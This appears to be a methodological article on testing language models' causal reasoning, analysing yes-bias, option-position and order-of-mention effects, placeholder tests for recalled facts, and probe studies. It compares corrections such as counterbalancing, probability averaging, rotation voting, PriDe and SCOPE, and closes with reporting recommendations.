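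The researchers attribute the results of the 9B and 0.8B models to a fixed answer because one model almost always answered "yes" and the other almost always answered "no". That inference needs more support, since a model that always considers sentence 1 more stereotypical would also answer "yes" every time. Keeping the sentences in the same order but asking whether sentence 2 is more stereotypical than sentence 1 would distinguish the two explanations. A model that favors the first sentence would switch to "no", while one with a fixed "yes" would still answer "yes".

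In another part of the audit, the researchers presented 3,000 moral dilemmas and asked whether a person had done the right thing. Each question had only one action to judge, so there was no first option to favor. Qwen3.5-9B said "yes" to 93.3% of them, while two groups of human annotators did so for 36% and 45%. Qwen3.5-0.8B said "no" to at least 70%. Both results fit the fixed-answer explanation.

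With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-9B identified the stereotypical sentence 35.3% of the time when it came first and 93.9% when it came second. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that reasoning creates a preference for a position and that the preference reverses without reasoning. But the share of "yes" answers implied by the figures fell from 99.8% with reasoning to 20.7% without it. On the moral dilemmas, where position plays no role, it fell from 93.3% to 1.6%. A change in the model's tendency to say "yes" explains both changes.

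Someone testing causal questions should therefore report the share of "yes" answers alongside accuracy, and report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". The average of these two accuracies, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes". Testers can check whether the yes habit extends beyond causal questions by using single statements with no pair of events to order, such as "The hammer weighs two kilograms" after a passage that gives the hammer's weight.

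A constant choice of "neither" is harder to notice because it looks stable. Jev chose the insufficient-information option on 99.5% of the audit's ambiguous questions, and swapping the options changed at most 2.1% of its choices in any category. That option was correct on the ambiguous questions, but choosing it consistently is little evidence of how Jev would choose between the other two. On one question about who speaks proper English, Jev gave a probability of 64% to the insufficient-information option, 36% to a judge and 0% to a line cook. In a causal test with a "neither" option, the probabilities of the two directions can likewise reveal a preference that doesn't appear in the final answers.

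### Recalled facts

A swap test can't detect a model that recalls the answer, because "smoking causes cancer" is just as familiar in slot B as in slot A. Replacing the names is a better check. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂ and compared accuracy before and after. They used three benchmarks:

- CLadder has yes/no questions that state the relevant probabilities, and the table covers those about the effects of stepping in to change something.
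- CRASS asks what would have happened if an event had been different and offers four options.
- e-CARE asks for the more plausible cause or effect, as COPA does.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Smaller models, original → placeholders | Larger models, original → placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 50% | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% |
| CRASS | 25% | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 50% | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

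The five smaller models have 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The nine larger ones have at least 70 billion and include Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. The smaller models' averages on CRASS and e-CARE exclude Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, each less than the larger models lost on average.

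Yu and Zhou take these drops as evidence that models rely on familiar words instead of causal structure. The CLadder result supports this best, because the passage contains the information needed to answer. Accuracy fell most for stories about familiar causes, by 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, but rose by 8.8 points for stories about water. The effect should not vary so much by subject if placeholders simply made every question harder.

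The larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE are weaker evidence because the researchers replaced every noun in those questions with a placeholder. Doing the same to the COPA question about the broken toe would give "The X₁ broke his X₂", with the alternatives "He got a X₃ in his X₄" and "He dropped a X₅ on his X₆". A careful human could still guess from the verb "dropped", but could no longer use the facts that hammers are heavy and socks are harmless. A reasoner needs those facts to judge which cause is more plausible, so lower accuracy here doesn't show that a model reasoned badly with the original words.

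Some of the CLadder questions also seem to have lost their meaning. Yu and Zhou give three examples in which Qwen2.5-14B changed from right to wrong. In one, the passage calls freckles X₃ but the question asks about X₂. In another, the passage mentions people who "drink coffee" and the question asks about "X₂ coffee", which appears nowhere else. Yu and Zhou chose these examples for their unusually large drops in confidence, so such mistakes may be rare overall. But any question with mismatched names lowers accuracy for a reason unrelated to recall.

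There are two controls, but accuracy was already low in both, which left little room for placeholders to reduce it. On CLadder's questions about observed probabilities, accuracy barely changed, from 50.8% without placeholders to 51.2% with them. Placeholders also made almost no difference on questions that already used invented words, where the models that still varied their answers scored near chance. These results are compatible with the explanation from recalled facts, but they don't rule out a general difficulty with placeholders.

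When questions about interventions used invented words, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to all of them and Mistral 7B answered "yes" to 92%. Both models varied their answers more on questions with familiar words. Replacing familiar words can thus expose a habit of giving the same answer, and part of a drop in accuracy may come from that habit rather than from the missing facts. Comparing the share of "yes" answers before and after the replacement would show how much of the drop comes from the habit.

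The numbering also creates a problem for tests of order, because Yu and Zhou number the placeholders by first appearance, so X₁ always comes before X₂ in the text. A model could use the numbers to follow the order of mention, even in a passive question. Randomly assigned names such as "Quab" and "Blaong" avoid this. If a model answers both directions correctly with such names, whichever event the passage mentions first, neither recall nor order plausibly explains its answers.

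### Answers that the activations contain but the output does not

Ding and Zhang argue that when models answer causal questions wrongly, they have often encoded the right answer but fall back on common sense when they reply. As evidence, they report that linear probes recovered nearly every right answer on their 80 counter-commonsense items, while the models' own yes/no answers were right about half the time or less.

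The models' "yes" rates suggest a different explanation for many of the errors, a habit of answering "yes". Of the nine instruction-tuned models that Ding and Zhang list, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat answered "yes" to all 80 items. Three others answered "yes" to between 87.5% and 95% of the items, and the remaining four to between 19% and 80%. The two models that always answered "yes" had an accuracy of 47.5%, exactly what blindly answering "yes" would produce, although Ding and Zhang say that this is not the case for the low accuracy they report.

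Cohen's kappa supports the same conclusion for the other models. It would be about −1 for a model that always followed common sense and 0 for one whose answers were unrelated to the evidence. The observed values ran from −0.26 to 0.08, and only the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was clearly below zero. Most of the spoken answers were therefore nearly unrelated to the evidence rather than opposed to it.

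When Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5-7B whether one event caused the other, it was right on 26.3% of the items. It was right on 71.3% when it chose between two arrows, and on 98.8% when it chose between two directions labeled A and B. The 98.8% score isn't clear evidence that the model knew the answers it missed in the yes/no format, because the correct direction was always option A and a model that always chose A would score 100%. The correct yes/no answer was always "yes", so 26.3% is also the share of "yes" answers.

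A related test provides evidence against a simple preference for A. With "A. Yes" and "B. No" as the options, the same model chose A less than 40% of the time when A was correct. It might still favor A when the options are two directions, where the first option also follows the order in which the question names the events. Swapping the two directions would show whether it does.

The probe results don't show whether the model uses the information that the probe decodes. Ding and Zhang tried to find out by changing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B in three ways.

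The first experiment removed the direction in the activations that best separated paired questions such as "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?" On 30 commonsense pairs, this reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The information in that direction therefore influences the model's predictions in some way.

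They then adjusted the strength of that direction without removing it. Accuracy on the 80 items stayed between 48.7% and 51.2%, compared with 50% before. There is no sign that this one direction controls the answer the model gives, but with so few items, the test could have missed a change of up to about ten points.

Finally, Ding and Zhang took 42 items the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from a commonsense item it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 (57.1%). Using activations from random items corrected 13, and using the average difference between the two groups corrected eight. They conclude that the copied activation carries enough information to correct more than half of the errors.

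The copying took place after the model's last layer, when the only step left is to turn the last token's activation into an output. The model should therefore give the answer that belongs to the copied activation, whatever the original question was. On this reading, 24 is just the number of cases in which both items had the same correct answer. The experiment doesn't show that the model had the right answer to the original question and failed to output it.

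The probe may also respond to the form of the question. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its labels partly coincide with the question format and say that a more controlled set of items provides better evidence. On those items, the probe was always right for Qwen2.5-14B, but so was the model, which answered "yes" to all 48 items with a direct cause and "no" to all 96 without one. These items therefore show no gap between internal and stated answers. When the researchers left two of the six item types out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model's stated answers stayed correct.

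Wording also affects the probes' accuracy. Probes trained on one of five phrasings averaged 67.2% accuracy on another, and a probe trained on passive questions scored 50%, or chance, on the original wording. A signal that represented only which event causes which should not depend so heavily on phrasing.

The study shows that a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones in this dataset, and that low yes/no accuracy is poor evidence of missing knowledge. It gives much weaker evidence that the models knew the answers but could not state them. Showing that would require controlled items on which the model's stated answers are wrong and the probe's are right. It would also require correcting the model's answer by changing the internal signal, without copying in the answer from another item.

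### From response pattern to likely cause

A model can have several habits at once, and they can change with the prompt. In Yu and Zhou's study, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every intervention question that used invented words, but it answered "yes" to 70% of Ding and Zhang's 80 items. A tester should therefore measure the share of "yes" answers and the ordinary variation on the same questions that produced the failed pairs.

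| What the answers do | Likely cause | Check that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Change as often between identical prompts as between orders | Random variation on uncertain questions | Running each order several times |
| Change more often between orders than between identical prompts, without favoring a slot | Order effects that differ between questions | Comparing the flip rate and positional skew |
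| Follow A when the texts or the letters swap | Preference for a letter | Swapping whole lines leaves the choice unchanged |
| Follow the first line when the texts or whole lines swap, with active and passive wording | Option-position heuristic | Swapping only the letters leaves the choice unchanged |
| Name the first-mentioned event as the cause in active and passive questions | Order-of-mention heuristic | The answer stays with the same event when only the option slots change |
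| "Yes" to both directions in active and passive wording | Constant-answer habit | "Yes" share near 100% and balanced accuracy near 50% |
| "Neither" in every order, even when the passage states a cause | Constant-answer habit | Probabilities of the two directions |
| Stay the same in every order, but contradict the passage when it conflicts with familiar facts | Recalled facts | Randomly assigned invented names change the answers |
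| Wrong in one format but right in another, in every option order | Knowledge that the first format fails to elicit | Controlled items, and changes to the internal signal that correct the answer |

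## Reducing the effect of position on answers and scores

A tester can correct for position in the score or in the answers. Correcting the score leaves the model's answers unchanged and estimates how well the model does when asked each question once. To correct the answers, the tester combines several of them or adjusts the model's probabilities, then scores the result.

The same data can give two different scores. In *Bits or permutations?*, the small model Qwen3-0.6B was right 49.4% of the time, averaged over single orders. When the researchers averaged its probabilities over four orders before picking an answer, it was right 54.8% of the time. The second score describes the model combined with a procedure that asks each question four times, rather than the model alone.

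Telling a model to ignore position takes less work than either approach, but it did not help when *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The prompt included a warning that the options were shuffled and an instruction to consider them fairly. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the four answer positions rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

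### Counterbalancing

In counterbalancing, the tester presents every item in every order and averages the accuracies. This removes the average effect of position on the score, but it does not stop the model from changing its answers when the order changes.

A tester who can run only one prompt per item can show half of the items in one order and half in the other, but won't see which answers change when the order is reversed. The split should be exact, because tossing a coin for each of 200 items gives a split of 107 to 93 or more uneven over a third of the time.

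### Averaging the probabilities

Averaging across option orders corrects the answer for position. The tester asks the question with the options in each order, matches each letter's probability to the option it stood for, averages the probabilities for each option and picks the option with the highest average.

Suppose that, based on content alone, a model favors "The hammer caused the broken toe" over the reverse by odds of 2 to 1, and that being listed first triples an option's odds. The odds for the hammer sentence are then 6 to 1 when it is option A and 2 to 3 when it is option B.

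| | Hammer is option A | Hammer is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "hammer caused toe" | 85.7% | 40.0% | 62.9% |
| Probability of "toe caused hammer" | 14.3% | 60.0% | 37.1% |
| Answer | hammer | toe | hammer |

Before averaging, the model answers this item correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other, so it gets half a point under counterbalancing. The averaged answer is correct and gets a full point.

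Some testers average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which amounts to multiplying the odds and taking the square root. Here that gives √(6 × ⅔) = 2, the odds from the content alone. With two options, both kinds of average always lead to the same answer. With four options, *Bits or permutations?* found almost no difference in accuracy between them.

Averaging can also make a model give the same wrong answer in every order. If the content led the model to favor the toe by 2 to 1, it would still be right when the hammer came first, but its averaged answer would be wrong. Ok and colleagues measured this effect on questions with at least three options by combining each order with its reverse. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that models answered with the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points. In about nine in ten of these new stable errors, the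 model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other.

### Voting over rotations

In a majority vote, the tester rotates the options through the positions, matches each chosen letter to the option it labeled, and takes the option chosen most often. This method needs only the answers, so it works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

For a two-option causal item, one answer per order is not enough, because a model that changes its answer when the options are swapped produces a one-to-one tie. Repeating each order helps. With ten runs per order, the model in the example would choose the hammer about 13 times out of 20 on average. With three options in three rotations, a model that always picks position A chooses each option once, so its final answer depends on the tie-breaking rule.

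In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) compared voting with two other strategies that need no answer key. In one, the model answers without seeing the options and then matches its answer to one of them. In the other, it sees one option at a time and scores each from 0 to 100. The table shows accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions.

| Method | Requests per question | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
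|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.3% | 59.1% |
| Vote over four rotations | 4 | 82.1% | 85.4% | 75.2% | 61.9% |
| Answer first, then match | 2 | 81.6% | 83.1% | 68.5% | 59.4% |
| Score each option alone | 4 | 82.5% | 85.9% | 67.5% | 55.9% |
| One order, with reasoning | 1 | 89.1% | 86.8% | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Vote, with reasoning | 4 | 88.9% | 90.3% | 78.4% | 70.7% |

Voting without reasoning raised accuracy for all four models, here and on a set of school science questions, but most of the gains were small. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, it corrected 28 answers and made 25 correct ones wrong, which is no real evidence of an improvement. Answering first beat a single order in one of the eight combinations of model and question set, and scoring options alone beat it in three.

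Both of those strategies have weaknesses that would matter in a causal test. The matching step shows the model a list of options again, so its choice can still depend on their order. Scoring each option separately removes the effect of order, but it also keeps the model from comparing the options, and it often produces ties. On 21% of the MMLU questions, whether Llama's answer counted as correct depended on how the researchers broke a tie. An option such as "none of the above" also makes no sense without the others.

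Based on the table, reasoning seems worth trying before voting. GPT-4.1 mini gained 7.3 points from a single request with reasoning and 0.3 points from four requests without it. Reasoning uses more text per request, so the number of requests understates the computation it needs.

Voting produced a larger gain in *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026), a system that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about research papers. The system runs each multiple-choice question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in one rotation, then takes a vote, keeping the original answer if all three differ. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92% on 50 test questions, a gain of four answers. If a changed answer were equally likely to become right or wrong, four improvements out of four would have a two-sided p-value of 0.125. Chauhan notes that the sample is small. Voting also corrected two answers on the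 41 development questions, which had been used to decide whether to adopt it.

The system had chosen option D for 22 of the 50 test questions. Chauhan took this as a sign of position bias because the correct answers were probably spread about evenly across the options. After the vote, the system still chose D 20 times. Only four of its answers were then wrong, so at least 16 of those 20 were right. D was therefore the correct answer to at least 32% of the questions, which explains part of the apparent preference for it.

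When a vote uses only some of the possible orders, the choice of orders matters. With four options, reversing the original order A, B, C, D gives D, C, B, A, and rotating it by one place can give B, C, D, A. Both put A last, so a model that always picks the last slot would choose A twice and D once across the three orders. Rotating by two places instead avoids this because no slot holds the same option twice.

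### Dividing out the slot preference

PriDe, which *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduced in 2023, corrects answers at a much lower cost. It estimates the model's preference for each slot from a sample of questions and removes it from the rest:

1. Take about 5% of the questions and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each of these questions, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations, and convert the results back into probabilities that add up to 100%. Every option has stood at every letter, so what remains is the preference for the letter and its slot.
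3. Average these preferences over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the preference for that letter, and pick the largest result.

The method needs no answer key. For a four-option test, it takes about 1.15 prompts per question, compared with four for a full set of rotations. It uses probabilities, which the researchers estimated for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 100 sampled answers to each prompt.

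In the hammer example, the estimated preference is 75% for A and 25% for B. When the hammer is option B, the toe's 60% becomes 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 and the hammer's 40% becomes 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6, so the corrected answer is the hammer.

That calculation uses the item's own slot preference, but for most questions the correction uses the sample average. If the average preference for A were only 55%, the corrected answer would still be the toe when the toe came first. If it were 90%, the correction would be too large, and the answer would be wrong when the hammer came first. The corrected answer is right in both orders only if the estimate lies between 60% and 85.7%.

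This helps explain why the correction barely changes how often models flip, even though it makes the flips less skewed towards one slot. Ok and colleagues found that PriDe reduced the average gap between a model's best and worst slots from 16.7 to 9.6 points. Combining each order with its reverse reduced the gap to 8.2 points, and using both methods reduced it to 5.3. But the ranking of two models on a benchmark depended on the order in 15.4% of cases with or without PriDe, and in 10.6% after combining orders. A tester who wants to rank models therefore gains more from combining orders than from PriDe.

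### Placing correct answers against the preference

*SCOPE* (2025) changes where the correct options stand. It first sends a model 1,000 prompts with no meaningful content, each asking for a choice between random letters, and records the share pᵢ of choices that go to each slot i. It then puts the correct option in slot i with probability

qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ)

so that the least popular slots hold the correct answer most often. It also removes the option labels and tends to place the most similar wrong option far from the right one.

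The formula doesn't correct the score as intended, because it doesn't give every model the same chance of a lucky guess. A model that chooses only by position is right with probability p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ = n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ), which equals 1/n if the model has no position preference and is lower otherwise. Suppose two models can each answer 40% of the questions on a two-option test without guessing. The one that guesses evenly between the slots scores 70%. The one that picks the first slot on 90% of its guesses gets only 18% of its guesses right and scores 50.8%. On a counterbalanced test, both score 70%, and their preferences don't have to be measured first.

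The penalty can be extreme. *SCOPE* reports a lucky-guess rate of 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four-option questions. By the formula, if the model chose a slot on at least 5% of the empty prompts, that slot held the correct answer at most 2% of the time. Each model also gets its own answer key, so differences between models' scores partly reflect differences between the keys.

A strong model rarely guesses, so position bias has little effect on its accuracy. On 500 commonsense questions, each asked five times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right at least three times on 419 questions with the original layout and 417 with SCOPE. Its answers were more consistent with SCOPE. The number of questions it got right all five times rose from 337 to 398, and the number on which it chose a wrong option all five times rose from 34 to 59.

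### Spending a fixed budget

Each extra order requires another run of the model. *Bits or permutations?* examines when the extra runs are worthwhile for someone who runs a small model on their own machine. Such a user can also reduce the resources each run needs by storing the model's weights less precisely, in 8, 6, 4 or 3 bits instead of 16. The researchers tested two Qwen3 models on 1,200 questions and measured resource use as the amount of weight data the model reads, with one 16-bit run counted as 1.

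| Precision and orders averaged | Cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |

Averaging two orders with 6-bit weights gave better results than using one order with 16-bit weights, and took fewer resources. Reducing the weights to 4 bits to make room for four orders did not help, and at 3 bits both models were close to chance however many orders the researchers averaged. They recommend using 6-bit weights and putting the remaining resources toward averaging up to four orders. The second order brings most of the benefit. At 16 bits, it added 3.5 of the 5.3 points that the smaller model gained from four orders, and 3.2 of the larger model's 3.8.

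These are very small models with the simplest kind of rounding, and the researchers can't explain why 6 bits scored slightly higher than 16, so the figures are a poor guide to what a large model would gain. Someone testing a model through a company's interface usually has to choose instead between testing each item in more orders and testing more items. Adding new items generally makes the average score more precise, but only repeating an item in different orders shows whether the model's answer changes with the order.

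### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging over option orders does not correct for the order in which each option mentions the two events. Suppose the slot has no effect, the content favors the hammer by 2 to 1, and the model prefers statements that name the toe first by 4 to 1. With active wording, "The broken toe caused the dropped hammer" names the toe first, so the odds for the hammer are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%, in both option orders. The average is therefore also 33%, and the model gives the same wrong answer in both orders.

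The passive wording, "The broken toe was caused by the dropped hammer", names the toe first and raises the hammer's probability from 33% to 89%. Averaging over the active and passive wordings gives 61% and the right answer, so a two-option item needs the full set of active and passive prompts. The results should also include the difference between 33% and 89%, because a user who asks only once will get one or the other.

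Yes/no pairs have no option slots to average over, and averaging the active and passive versions doesn't remove a bias toward "yes". A correction similar to PriDe could help. For example, the model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% when asked whether the hammer broke the toe gives it 60% when asked the reverse. If tests on separate statements, half of them true, showed that the model favors "yes" by 5 to 1, dividing the odds by 5 would reduce them from 19 to 1 to 3.8 to 1 for the first question, and from 1.5 to 1 to 0.3 to 1 for the reverse. The answers would then be "yes" to the first and "no" to the reverse. The correction still allows "no" to both questions, which is the correct result when only a confounder links the events.

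PINE and varied word order in training change the model, and asking for a causal graph changes the task, so results from these remedies don't show how the original model answers the original questions.

Combining answers can also hide instability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.9% after voting in Hanna and Feng's test, but its individual answers changed with the order on 54.7% of the questions. A vote over all rotations gives the same result whichever rotation comes first, so its flip rate across those rotations is always zero, but orders outside that set can still change the result. In *Bits or permutations?*, averaging over four rotations gave a different answer from averaging over four rotations of the reversed list on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one, both at 16 bits.

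Disagreement between the orders is also a sign that an answer may be wrong. When the researchers compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right one had more agreement across orders about 70% of the time for the smaller model and 80% for the larger, counting ties as half.

### Reporting a paired causal test

A report of a paired causal test should let readers see what the model did before any correction.

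| Result | What to give |
|---|---|
| Item and pair accuracy | Both figures, the number of pairs with each combination of correct answers, and the scores for guessing and for constant answers |
| Flips and their direction | The flip rate before any averaging or voting, the disagreement between identical runs, and how many flips follow each slot or the first-named event |
| Results by order | Accuracy for each option order, each order of mention and each correct answer, with the share of "yes" answers |
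| Intervals | A 95% interval for every main figure, computed over pairs |
| Prompts | The full text of every version, with the model version and settings |

A tester who also corrects for position by averaging, voting or dividing out a preference should report the corrected score next to the uncorrected one, with the number of prompts per item.

The margin of error for item accuracy depends on how the two answers in a pair are related. Suppose a model has an item accuracy of 50% on 200 reversed-direction pairs, where the correct answers in each pair are one "yes" and one "no". Treating the 400 answers as independent gives a margin of ±4.9 points. If the model always says "yes", it gets exactly one answer right in every pair, so it would score 50% on any set of such pairs and the margin is zero. If it follows the order of mention in the passage, it gets both answers in a pair right or both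 wrong, and the margin is ±6.9 points.

Resampling gives an interval for the score in both cases. The tester draws 200 pairs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these scores. All versions of a pair must stay together, and if several pairs come from one story, the tester should draw whole stories.

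The tester can compare two methods or models on the same pairs by applying the sign test to the pairs that only one of them gets right. Hanna and Feng did the equivalent for single questions and adjusted the p-values because they made 36 comparisons on each question set.

The report should give the prompts word for word, including any worked examples and any sentence that introduces the events, because each can name one event first. It should also explain how the tester extracted the answers and handled unusable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to 35 of Hanna and Feng's MMLU questions when asked for only a letter. Its accuracy was 84.5% with those counted as wrong and 87.1% with them left out, and this 2.6-point difference was larger than its gain from voting.
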